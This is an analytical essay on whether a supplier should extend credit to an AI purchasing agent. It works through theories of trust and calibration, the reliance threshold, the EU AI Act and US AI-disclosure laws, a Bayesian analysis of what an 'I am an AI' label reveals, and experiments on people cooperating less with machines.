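# AI disclosure and the evidence for trusting an AI counterparty

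## Trust, reliance and calibration

An AI agent is a software system that runs on an AI model, plans its own steps with limited human direction and acts through tools. It can compare prices, place an order or negotiate with another firm's software. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. An AI label, or AI disclosure, is any statement or mark used to tell the other party that it is dealing with an AI system. Whoever receives one still has to decide whether to rely on the counterparty, the other party to the deal. That decision involves questions about machines as well as the older problem of when to depend on someone whose conduct one cannot control.

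Suppose a supplier receives this message: "I am an AI agent buying for Firm B; ship goods worth 40,000 on 30-day credit." The goods cost the supplier 36,000, so it gains 4,000 if the payment arrives and loses 36,000 if it never does. The supplier has not dealt with this agent before and has to decide now whether to ship, but it will not find out for a month whether it chose well.

### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

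The supplier's trust is its expectation that it will be paid, and this counts as trust only because the supplier stands to lose if it isn't. Reliance is acting on that expectation, here by shipping the goods. The counterparty's trustworthiness is how likely it actually is to pay, whatever the supplier believes.

Researchers have often failed to separate trust from reliance. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on how people use automated systems, Lee and See found definitions of trust as an expectation, an intention and a behaviour. They chose to define it as an "attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable. They based this choice on Ajzen and Fishbein's model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An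 operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on. Similarly, the supplier may expect Firm B to pay but decline the order because its own warehouse is empty, or doubt that Firm B will pay but ship anyway because the goods are about to spoil.

This is still the definition that researchers on trust in AI use most, according to Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) in *To Trust or Distrust AI*. They conclude that a study that records only whether people followed an AI's advice has measured reliance, not trust. Trust and reliance can differ considerably. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, describe a 1994 experiment in which information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

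### The dispute over trusting machines

Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the usual starting point, Annette Baier's 1986 remark that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". An alarm clock that fails to ring only disappoints its owner, whereas a friend who promised to wake her and did not bother has let her down. People can also rely on each other without trust. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, describes a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows both facts has good reason to rely on the adviser but no reason to trust him.

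Philosophers disagree about what the client must believe about the adviser in order to trust him. For Baier, the client must believe that the adviser acts out of goodwill. For Russell Hardin, the client must believe that the adviser wants to keep the relationship going and so counts the client's interests among his own. For Katherine Hawley, the client must believe that the adviser has committed himself to doing the job. On a deflationary position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists under "risk-assessment views", trusting someone is only judging the risk of relying on them to be low, and relying on them. Critics object that this erases the difference between trusting a friend and relying on an alarm clock.

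Much of the case against trusting machines follows from these accounts. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, breaks trust into five components. The person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it is competent, is vulnerable to its actions, may feel betrayed if it fails, and believes it is motivated by goodwill or obligation. He grants that AI can meet the first three but argues that it fails the last two, because it has no emotional states and cannot bear responsibility for its actions. AI could qualify under a purely "rational" account of trust, which disregards motives, but Ryan replies that such an account describes reliance, not trust. He was writing about narrow AI, systems for specific tasks, and arguing against a European Commission expert group that wanted the technology itself, along with its makers, to count as trustworthy. He also worried that talk of trustworthy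 AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it.

Pritchard's argument is newer and in one respect goes further. He considers AI as a source of information and starts from the condition that a trustworthy informant must at least present what it believes to be true. Generative AI, on his view, does not understand its own output and so believes none of it, which makes it more like a thermometer than a liar. He acknowledges that some people dispute this lack of understanding, and a reader who agrees with them can reject the argument at this step. Even if AI cannot be trusted as an informant, it might still deserve the kind of trust people place in objects such as parachutes. For this, Pritchard requires what epistemologists call safety, which means that the good outcome could not easily have failed to occur. A parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly jams at every pull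 is statistically reliable but unsafe. He claims that generative AI is unsafe in this way, so it does not deserve even the trust people give to objects. He leaves open whether later agentic systems might differ, though he doubts it, since people usually describe them as extensions of generative AI.

By contrast, Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, do not model the trustworthiness of AI on that of people. On their account, an AI system is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come from its function. A system whose function is to diagnose correctly is trustworthy at diagnosis if it dependably does so, and it needs no goodwill or beliefs. This explains why engineers and regulators list safety and explainability among the marks of trustworthy AI. The account raises a problem for commerce, however, because function-based obligations help the party who relies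 on a system only where the function serves that party. Suppose Firm B built its purchasing agent to obtain goods on credit and delay payment for as long as possible. The agent would fulfil its function perfectly by doing so, but the supplier would be foolish to trust it.

A different defence rests on how people behave. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) accept that AI models are tools without real intent. But they argue that "reliance" is the wrong word for people's attitude towards these models, because people attribute intent to them anyway and can feel betrayed when they fail. Ryan would call this misplaced trust. The two positions are compatible, since Jacovi and colleagues describe the attitude, while Ryan judges whether AI deserves it.

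Most of this dispute is about wording and doesn't affect the supplier's decision. On the risk-assessment views, expecting payment with 36,000 at stake is trust in a thin sense, and that is enough for deciding on credit. Ryan's point about responsibility is still relevant, because if no money arrives, the supplier's complaint has to be against Firm B or whoever deployed the agent, so it matters a great deal who that is. Pritchard's parachute example is relevant too, because it shows that a good payment rate gives little reassurance if a small change in conditions could have made it much worse.

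The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that monitoring and constraining another person reduces the risk but, perhaps past some threshold, also means trusting them less. Lee and See make a related observation in engineering, where trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation is impractical. A supplier that demands proof at every step is therefore partly gathering grounds for trust and partly reducing how much trust it needs.

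### What trust can rest on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting an automated system into performance, process and purpose. Performance is how reliably and predictably the system achieves the operator's goals, now and in the past. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended. These grounds parallel ability, integrity and benevolence in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's influential account of trust between people.

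For the purchasing agent, performance covers whether its earlier orders led to payment on day 30. Process covers how it decides what to order, for example whether it checks a budget first, and whether a forged instruction could steer it. Purpose covers what Firm B deployed it to do. Lee and See mostly had in mind machines whose designers meant to help the operator, such as a ship's navigation system, but a purchasing agent works for the buyer. Its purpose may be legitimate and still include paying late or pressing for credit that a cautious supplier would refuse. Lee and See's discussion leaves room for this, since they include under purpose whether the other party has a motive to lie.

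People also infer one basis for trust from another. An operator who has watched a controller perform well may infer that its algorithm is sound, and one who knows what the designers intended may infer how the machine will perform. These inferences fill gaps in the evidence, but they can be wrong, and trust suffers when they conflict with what people observe. Lee and See cite work on managers in which a mismatch between stated intentions and conduct was especially damaging to trust. They also report that trust with a single basis tends to be more volatile than trust with several. A supplier who knows only that the last three invoices were paid has little basis for judging why the fourth is late. If it also knows that the agent cannot order beyond an approved budget, it has some reason to suspect a delay rather than a default.

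In studies of personal relationships, trust begins with finding the other person predictable, then dependable, and finally becomes something like faith. Shoshana Zuboff found a similar order among workers adapting to new technology, who moved from trial and error to understanding and then to a leap of faith. The supplier in the case is being asked for credit before it has any experience of dealing with the AI counterparty.

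### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when its strength matches trustworthiness. Lee and See show this as a diagonal line on a graph of a person's trust against the system's capability. Points above the line represent overtrust, which leads to misuse of a system. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Points below the line represent undertrust, which leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

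Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", which can mislead. Jacovi and colleagues reserve "distrust" for the belief that the other party may act against one's interests, which is different from merely lacking the belief that it will act well. Scharowski and colleagues found some support for this distinction in an online experiment where 1,485 participants rated trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted their answers to a standard questionnaire better than a model with a single factor. A supplier facing an unknown agent would normally just lack trust in it, which is a reason to ask for more information, whereas distrust would be a reason to refuse.

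Resolution is the degree to which differences in capability show up as differences in trust. It reflects whether a person can tell good systems from bad ones, which calibration alone does not measure. Suppose the supplier deals with agents whose real chances of payment range from 0.6 to 0.99, but its confidence ranges only from 0.85 to 0.9. Its resolution is poor, even if its average confidence matches the average chance of payment.

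Specificity describes what trust applies to. Functional specificity means trusting each function of a system separately, so that an agent's good record in choosing the right parts does not increase confidence that its invoices will be paid. Temporal specificity means that trust changes as the system's capability changes over time or across situations. Both matter for software agents because Firm B could replace the underlying model or cut the agent's budget overnight without changing its name or writing style.

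Experiments can test how well people calibrate their trust, but researchers have not agreed on what the terms mean. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed studies from 2012 to mid-2022 and found no single definition of appropriate trust. One early study defined calibration as a relation between the user's reliance, which is an act, and the system's reliability. Lee and See instead defined it in terms of the user's trust, which they treat as an attitude.

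### Contracts, and trust that is right by luck

Jacovi and colleagues hold that all trust in AI is trust in some "contract", meaning any behaviour that a person expects of the system, whether or not anyone has written it down. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can do so and accepts being vulnerable to its actions. If she perceives no risk, there is no trust. Jacovi and colleagues insist on stating the contract explicitly, because a system may keep one contract and break another.

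They illustrate this with a classifier that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. With only that information, a user has no reason to trust its answers. But suppose an explanation of the model shows that it is usually right on certain kinds of input. A user who knows this can tell when to trust the model, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

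The contract that matters to the supplier is "40,000 arrives by day 30". It is easy to confuse this with related contracts, such as "the agent describes the order accurately" or "the agent replies promptly". The agent could keep both of those even if the supplier is never paid.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness caused it, and unwarranted otherwise. To tell the two apart, they ask whether a person's trust would change if the system's real ability to keep the contract changed. Their example is a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, but a good interface does not make the predictions accurate. If a user's trust comes from the interface, it would stay the same if the model got worse, so it is unwarranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this by measuring trust, secretly or openly making the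 model better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

This means trust can be at the right level and still be unwarranted. Suppose the real chance that Firm B pays is 0.95, and two suppliers each estimate it at 0.95. The first relied on the agent's fluent message and attractive logo, and the second on records of how Firm B's past orders turned out. Both are calibrated, and both are right to ship. If Firm B then runs into trouble and the chance of payment drops to 0.5, the logo will not change, so the first supplier will still estimate 0.95 and keep shipping. The second has at least some chance of noticing, because missed payments will appear in the records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust "well-grounded" if its object is trustworthy and "justified" if it rests on good evidence. In those terms, the first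 supplier's trust was initially well-grounded but not justified.

Some writers use "warranted" more loosely. Scharowski and colleagues define warranted trust as trust in an AI that is trustworthy, and Jacovi and colleagues note that others call it calibrated trust. The causal definition is stricter, and the case of the logo shows why that is useful. If nothing keeps trust in line with trustworthiness, the two will stop matching when either changes.

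The definition is hard to carry over to trade because Jacovi and colleagues restrict it to a person's trust in an AI model. They treat trust in a model that comes from trust in its developer as trust between people by proxy. They do not apply the warranted/unwarranted distinction to such trust, because people who are able and willing to keep a promise may still fail to if they catch a cold. Firm B's payment is exposed to this sort of accident, since it depends on the firm's solvency as well as on the software. But the intervention test still makes sense for the agent and the firm together, because one can ask whether any piece of evidence would look different if payment were less likely.

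### The reliance threshold

How much trust is enough depends on the stakes. Let *p* be the probability that the supplier receives payment, *G* its gain if it does, and *L* its loss if it does not. Shipping then has an expected value of

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Refusing the order is worth zero. Shipping is the better choice when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to *p*(*G* + *L*) > *L*. The reliance threshold, the probability above which relying has a positive expected value, is therefore

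*p*\* = *L* / (*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 4,000 and *L* = 36,000, the threshold is 36,000 / 40,000 = 0.9. The supplier should ship only if it thinks the chance of payment is above 90%, because one default loses as much as nine good orders earn.

| Probability of payment | Expected value of shipping |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | −16,000 |
| 0.80 | −4,000 |
| 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.95 | +2,000 |
| 0.99 | +3,600 |

The threshold is high because the margin is thin, not because the buyer is an AI agent. If the same goods had cost the supplier 20,000, the threshold would be 0.5, and a buyer whose payment was fairly doubtful would be worth the risk. The formula also simplifies by treating payment as all or nothing, placing no value on future business, and assuming that the supplier cares only about the average result. A small firm that would go bankrupt if it lost 36,000 should want a probability of payment well above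 0.9.

A similar rule appears in work on trust between software agents. In a Practical Ethics blog post, Giubilini quotes Taddeo's account of "e-trust", in which an agent divides a potential partner's successful actions by its total actions and compares the result with a threshold. The formula above gives a reason to choose a particular threshold. The rule still has the weakness shown by Pritchard's parachute example, because a ratio from past orders is a good estimate of *p* only if the next order resembles them.

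In a single yes-or-no decision, a calibration error costs money only if it puts the supplier's estimate on the wrong side of the 0.9 threshold. A supplier that estimates the probability at 0.99 when it is really 0.92 overtrusts, but shipping is still the right decision. One that estimates 0.95 when the truth is 0.85 ships at an expected loss of 2,000, and one that makes the reverse error forgoes an expected gain of 2,000.

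Resolution, the ability to tell good orders from bad ones, can be worth more than better calibration. Suppose ten agents each send a supplier the same order, and nine of the orders will certainly lead to payment while one certainly will not. A supplier that gives every order a 0.9 chance of payment is perfectly calibrated on average. If it ships all ten, it makes 36,000 on the good orders, loses 36,000 on the bad one, and breaks even. If it could identify the bad order beforehand, it would keep the 36,000, so it should pay at most that much in total for evidence that distinguishes the orders.

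## What an AI label tells the other party

Suppose a supplier receives an order in Firm B's name that begins "I am an AI agent". If that is true, the supplier knows that an AI sent the order, but not which system it was, who operates it, what the operator allows it to buy, or how often its orders lead to payment. The same true statement could come from a purchasing agent that Firm B has run for two years under a fixed budget, or from a program that a fraudster set up this morning.

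The sender also says it is "buying for Firm B" and, by asking for credit, implies that Firm B has approved the purchase. The supplier can check both claims with Firm B. It should keep them separate from the label, because a reader who takes in the whole message at once may attribute information from these claims to the label. Of the grounds for trust in Lee and See's review, the label bears only on process, or how the system works, and it shows only that software rather than a clerk placed the order.

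### Legal duties to disclose

In the European Union, the main duty to disclose comes from Article 50 of the AI Act, its general law on AI. The European Commission's *Article 50* page gives the text as it has stood since July 2026. A company that provides an AI system for direct interaction with people must design it so that they are clearly told, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply if this would be obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person in the circumstances. Systems that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes are also exempt, unless the public can use them to report a crime.

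The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, a regulation amending the AI Act came into force on 27 July and postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems. It did not postpone the disclosure duty. The only grace period in Article 50 is for a different duty, the machine-readable marking of generated text, images, audio and video. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

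The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply these rules to AI agents. An agent that makes bookings, negotiates contracts or executes purchases falls under the duty if it can interact with people while doing so. Its provider must design it to disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Knowing the principal would help the supplier far more than knowing that the buyer is software, but the duty to disclose the principal has a weaker legal basis. Article 50(1) covers only the artificial nature of the system, and the guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, points out that the guidelines also widen the duty from systems "intended" to interact with people to agents merely capable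 of it.

The disclosure duty protects natural persons, so the agent must identify itself as an AI to a clerk on the supplier's order desk. If the supplier's own software receives and answers the order and no person sees the output, the guidelines exclude the exchange as a call between machines. Lexgo adds that the duty still applies if the exchange is part of a chain that ends with a person.

The duty also falls on the agent's provider, which may not be the buyer. Firm B is the provider if it developed the agent for its own use under its own name. If Firm B bought the agent as a finished product, the software company that sold it had to build in the disclosure.

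The Commission expects that in most cases a provider can meet its Article 50 duty with one prominent notice before the first interaction, adding reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice. A line in the terms and conditions does not count, and neither does calling the system an "assistant". The notice must make clear that the other party is dealing with an AI, but it need not include the model's name, error rate or spending limits.

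State laws in the United States are mostly narrower. California's bot law (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 17941*) prohibits using a bot to mislead another person online about its artificial identity, but only if the person using it also means to deceive the other about the content of the communication in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under the section. A bill to amend the law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), stalled in committee in August 2025.

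The Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes* (2025) prohibit a business from using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to believe it is human, unless the business notifies the consumer. This applies even if the business does not intend to deceive. In Utah, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), a seller that uses generative AI with consumers must disclose it if they ask. Neither law would help the supplier, because it is a business selling goods rather than a consumer buying them. California's section is not limited to consumers, so it could apply to a purchasing agent that posed as a human buyer to obtain goods, if the supplier could prove intent to deceive.

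### What lawmakers want from the label

The European Commission says Article 50 aims to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud. It adds that when a system talks to people, the notice should let them make informed decisions, avoid relying on the system too much and "calibrate their trust". *No Bots About It*, by the law firm Steptoe, says California's legislators drafted the state's bot law partly to prevent election interference, such as fake news posted by automated Twitter accounts.

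None of these aims makes the label a mark of quality, and the aim of preventing overreliance suggests that lawmakers expect the label to make some readers more cautious. According to a recital in the AI Act, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, meeting the transparency duties does not indicate that the use of a system is lawful.

Calibration, which means matching trust to trustworthiness, is the most ambitious of these aims. It requires some knowledge of how trustworthy the other party is, and the label doesn't provide any. The label can help readers who already have well-founded beliefs about how AI agents behave, because they learn that those beliefs apply. The supplier has no such beliefs because it has never dealt with a purchasing agent.

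### The label under Bayes' rule

Disclosure could still be evidence of good conduct if honest operators are more likely to disclose than dishonest ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much disclosure should raise the probability of good conduct.

Suppose that, before it considers the label, the supplier puts the chance of payment at 0.80. Call an agent sound if its order will lead to payment and bad if it will not. Suppose also that 95% of sound agents disclose that they are AI, and 90% of bad ones do. The chance of payment given the label is then

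(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 / 0.94 ≈ 0.81.

Applied to 1,000 orders, the same calculation has 800 from sound agents, 760 of them labelled, and 200 from bad agents, 180 of them labelled. The supplier sees 940 labelled orders and would be paid for 760 of them. Shipping a labelled order has an expected value of about −3,660, compared with −4,000 for shipping an order without knowing whether it is labelled. The supplier should refuse the order in both cases, so the label has no value for its decision.

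The odds form of Bayes' rule shows what a more useful label would look like. A probability of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1 in favour of payment. To update, the supplier multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, the share of sound agents that disclose divided by the share of bad agents that disclose. Here the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the odds rise to 4.2 to 1. The reliance threshold of 0.9 is odds of 9 to 1, so the supplier needs a likelihood ratio of at least 9 / 4 = 2.25. If 95% of sound agents disclose, the label reaches that ratio only if at most 42% of bad agents disclose. A ratio of 1.06 would change the decision only for a supplier whose estimate was already between about 0.895 and 0.9.

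The table shows how the result depends on who discloses. All the shares are invented, and the starting chance is 0.80 throughout.

| Sound agents that disclose | Bad agents that disclose | Chance of payment with a label | Chance of payment without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | (never occurs) |
| 95% | 42% | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3% | 50% | 0.19 | 0.89 |

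The first AI disclosure is weak evidence that the operator intends to pay, and repeating it adds no further evidence, because a program that discloses once will disclose again whatever its operator intends. Several US states, including New York and Washington, require chatbots to repeat the disclosure every three hours during continued use, according to an overview by the law firm ZwillGen. A supplier that mistakenly counted each reminder as new evidence would multiply its odds by 1.06 each time and reach the threshold after fifteen reminders.

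### Cheap talk and costly signals

The economics of communication gives a reason to expect a narrow gap, though the shares of 95% and 90% are assumptions and a defender of disclosure could propose a wider one. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, commits the sender to nothing and cannot easily be verified. Cheap talk can still be informative when the sender and the receiver want the same outcome. For example, the supplier can believe the agent's request for a machine-readable invoice, since the agent would gain nothing by asking for a format it can't use.

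When a supplier sells on credit, buyers that will pay and buyers that won't both want it to ship. If a message made shipping more likely, both would send it, so the supplier would learn nothing from receiving it. Economists call this pooling. A supplier can therefore believe a label that says the buyer is an AI and still learn nothing from it about whether the buyer will pay.

A signal can separate the two buyers only if sending it is a greater burden for the bad one. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, a degree can be evidence of ability even if the course teaches nothing useful, because able students find it easier to complete. A flat application fee of 500 would not help the supplier tell the buyers apart, because it costs them both the same, and someone who plans to take goods worth 40,000 without paying would still be willing to spend 500.

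A refundable deposit comes closer. Suppose the supplier asks for 10,000, which it returns when the buyer pays and keeps if the buyer defaults. The deposit costs a buyer that pays only 100, which is one month's interest at 1%, but it costs a buyer that defaults the full 10,000. A fraudster may still accept these terms, because the goods are worth 30,000 more than the deposit. A deposit also fails to screen out firms that sincerely expect to pay and then run out of money, because a signal can reveal only what the sender knows, and those firms do not yet know that they are bad risks.

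Any sender can add "I am an AI agent" to a message with almost no effort or expense. Where disclosure is a legal duty, providers that omit the label risk a fine, so sound and bad operators alike have a reason to use products that include it. The better the law works, the closer the shares of sound and bad operators that disclose both get to 100%, and the closer the label's likelihood ratio gets to 1. With universal compliance, the supplier would know it was dealing with software but would have learned nothing about whether it would be paid. California's law gives dishonest operators a further reason to disclose, since disclosure protects them from liability under that section, though not under the rest of the law on fraud.

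### Whether candour reveals an honest operator

Labeling an agent as an AI is some evidence that its operator is honest about other things, because the operator could have passed the agent off as a person. People reasonably judge strangers in the same way.

The calculation above already allows for sound agents disclosing more often than bad ones, but there are reasons to assume the difference is small. When a software company builds the label into its product, the label reflects that company's compliance rather than Firm B's character. And if Firm B became insolvent, its agent would still disclose that it is software in the same words, so any confidence in payment that the supplier drew from the disclosure would be unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

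Disclosure would be stronger evidence that an agent can be trusted if it led to worse treatment. The next section covers experiments on how people and AI agents react to labels, which bear on whether it does. But a penalty that falls equally on every agent that discloses would work like the flat fee and would not separate sound buyers from bad ones.

The objection holds for one kind of fraud. Some swindles depend on a false human identity, such as a message that claims to come from Firm B's purchasing manager, whom the supplier's clerk has met. A program running such a swindle can't disclose that it is an AI without ruining the swindle. Suppose that half of all bad orders came from these swindles and never carried a label, while 90% of the other bad orders did. Only 45% of bad agents would then disclose, and a label would raise the chance of payment from 0.80 to 0.89, almost to the threshold.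 This effect probably wouldn't last, because once suppliers began to trust labelled orders, the swindler could impersonate Firm B's AI agent instead of its manager with no more effort.

### Base rates, tests and remedies

A better argument for the label is that the supplier can use it to decide which other information applies. Suppose the supplier's trade association reports that 85% of first orders from human buyers are paid for, compared with 93% of those from AI agents. With the label, the supplier knows to use the 93% figure, which is above the threshold. If the figure for agents were 75%, the same label would be a reason for more caution.

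In either case, the payment records provide the grounds for trust, and the label only shows which records to consult. This helps only if someone has collected the records and they cover agents like this one, and "AI agent" is a very broad class. A figure of 93% might come from large firms whose agents order under standing contracts, in which case it would be weak evidence about an unknown agent asking for credit. If suppliers began to ship because of that figure, bad buyers would join the class and the figure would become out of date.

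The label is more reliable as a guide to what the supplier should check. A clerk may reasonably be somewhat reassured when a human buyer sends a quick, well-informed reply late in the evening, because it suggests that the buyer is diligent. Software can reply like this at any hour with almost no effort, so once the clerk knows that the buyer is an agent, she should stop counting such replies in its favour. She may also want to know whether the agent can commit Firm B to a debt of 40,000, and whether someone could have planted a false instruction in a document it read.

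Disclosure can also help with legal remedies, mainly if it identifies the principal. The European Commission demands that agents name the person they act for, citing the need for transparency about "the delegation of authority and accountability". If the agent's provider omits the label, a regulator can fine the provider, but the fine does not pay the supplier's invoice. To recover 40,000, the supplier needs a claim against Firm B, which requires showing that Firm B was behind the order. A line of text naming Firm B does not prove this. The Commission suggests that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable form where feasible, such as through digital credentials, which belong with the signed identities examined in a later section.

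### Missing and false labels

A missing label can be more informative than a label. If 95% of sound agents and 90% of bad ones disclose, 40 of the 800 sound agents in the earlier example do not, and neither do 20 of the 200 bad ones. If the supplier discovers by some other means that an unlabelled order came from an agent, the chance of payment falls from 0.80 to 40 / 60, or about 0.67. That is a change of 13 percentage points, while disclosure changes the estimate by only one. Non-disclosure has the larger effect because it is rare in this example and twice as likely among bad agents, so it gives the supplier a reason to look more closely.

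This holds only where disclosure is normal, and there is some evidence that it is not. Arkose Labs, which sells tools for managing AI agents on business websites, claims that personal AI agents identify themselves less than 3% of the time. The figure appears in a product announcement, Help Net Security's *Arkose Labs expands Agent Trust Manager to govern agent sessions*, which does not explain how the company measured it. Arkose has a commercial interest in a low number because its product is designed to find agents that do not identify themselves. The figure also depends on how accurately the company detects those agents. If it mistakes people for agents, the true disclosure rate is higher than reported, and if it misses well-hidden agents, the true rate is lower. The figure covers only personal agents on websites, which may behave quite differently from a firm's purchasing agent.

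If disclosure is anywhere near that rare, a missing label is hardly evidence of anything. Arkose's software sorts agents into "self-disclosing good", "non-disclosing good" and malicious, so the company evidently expects many harmless agents not to disclose. Its chief executive, Kevin Gosschalk, describes agents changing how they identify themselves to avoid being blocked, which is one possible explanation. An agent with an honest purpose has the same reason to avoid a block as a dishonest one.

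Rare disclosure could in principle make the label more valuable. If 3% of sound agents and 1% of bad ones disclosed, a label would raise the chance of payment to 0.92, above the threshold (fourth row of the table). But bad operators could easily close that gap by adding one sentence. If half of the bad agents disclosed while sound agents still disclosed at 3%, a labelled order would have only a 0.19 chance of payment, and the supplier would be better off with an unlabelled one.

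A false claim to be human is more serious than a missing label. An agent may lack a label because its provider was careless or the law did not require one, but an operator whose agent claims to be a person has usually chosen to deceive. Suppose that 1% of sound agents and 10% of bad agents make this false claim. Once the supplier discovers that it is false, the chance of payment drops from 0.80 to about 0.29. But the supplier has to discover this first, and the Commission warns that people find it increasingly hard to tell humans from AI systems. The guidelines require providers to ensure that a system discloses that it is an AI whenever someone asks, so the clerk has good reason to ask. An admission would settle the matter, but the clerk could not rely on a denial because an agent built to deceive would also deny being an AI.

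A person can also falsely write "I am an AI agent", so the text alone cannot prove that the sender is one. Someone might do this to get into a faster ordering channel that a supplier reserves for software, or to blame a strange delivery address on a technical fault. The transparency duties offer little protection, because Article 50(1) requires AI systems to identify themselves to people and California's section covers people who use bots, but neither covers a person who pretends to be a bot.

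### What the label does justify

The supplier may take the label as a working assumption that it is dealing with software. Little goes wrong if the assumption is false, provided the supplier has not extended credit because of it. The supplier should keep a copy of the message, since a false statement about who the buyer is could matter in a later dispute. It should also direct its questions to Firm B and not only to the agent, because the agent could give another assurance, like the label, whether or not it was true.

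Research on AI as a source of information leads to a similar view of what trust needs. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes three verifiable properties that would justify people in trusting agents that gather and produce knowledge: demonstrable competence, falsifiability and intellectually virtuous behaviour. An agent demonstrates these through what it does and how its claims hold up, not by announcing that it is an AI agent. The paper is about knowledge, not credit, but trust in a buyer's ability to pay also needs evidence that someone can check.

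The supplier should still decline to ship on credit if the label is its only evidence. It could offer to ship if the buyer pays in advance, which removes the risk of default, or ask for evidence that sound buyers can provide much more easily than bad ones. From a starting chance of 0.80, the label and this further evidence need a combined likelihood ratio of at least 2.25, of which the label contributes a factor of 1.06.

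## How people and AI agents react to an AI label

A well-calibrated reader should hardly react to a label that raises the chance of payment only from 0.80 to 0.81. Experiments can test how real readers react. Some change only the label and keep the partner's conduct the same, so any difference in how participants treat the partner comes from the label. Others change the conduct under the same label. Trust is warranted, in the sense that actual trustworthiness causes it, only if people respond to changes in conduct.

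Most of these experiments use social dilemmas, games played for small sums of money in which each player earns more by being selfish but everyone earns more if all cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

### The machine penalty

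*Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko et al., 2019) reports an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot and were told, truthfully or falsely, which it was. The bots were better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing with a bot. These participants remained reluctant to cooperate throughout the game, even though they could see the bots cooperating.

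*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) ran nine experiments and found evidence against the obvious explanation that people expect machines to behave badly. One of the games, the Trust game, resembles a sale on credit. The first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. The first player is like a supplier, and the second is like a buyer who already has the goods. By letting the second player decide, the first player stands to gain 40 points or lose 30, so the reliance threshold is 30/70, or about 0.43.

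Participants who were told their partner was an AI expected it to be as cooperative as a human. They still cooperated less with it, but only when this served their own interests, and they felt guilty about exploiting people but not machines. A clerk who reacted this way would worry no more about being paid by an AI purchasing agent than by a human buyer, but might feel freer to overcharge the AI.

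People cooperate less with a partner they believe is a machine than with one they believe is human, and researchers call this difference the machine penalty. Anwar and Georgalos (2026) take the term from Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, and say in *Playing Against the Machine* that the penalty is clearest in games played only once and without communication.

The size of the penalty differs between countries. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, ran the Trust game and a single-round prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared them with 604 people in the United States from the earlier work. The Americans cooperated less with AI than with people. The Japanese participants cooperated equally with both and felt similarly about exploiting either, although the researchers had predicted some exploitation of AI in Japan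 too. The instructions were identical apart from language and currency, so the description of the AI alone cannot explain why only the Americans treated it worse. The Japanese participants came from an online labour market and 69% were men, so they may not represent the country.

The penalty persisted when people played games with language models. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that in all five games tested, people made more choices that lowered payoffs when their partner was an AI than when it was a person. In some of these games, a person had delegated the decision to the AI. Firm B is in a similar position to that person, since it has delegated its purchasing to an agent and would lose out if suppliers treated the agent worse.

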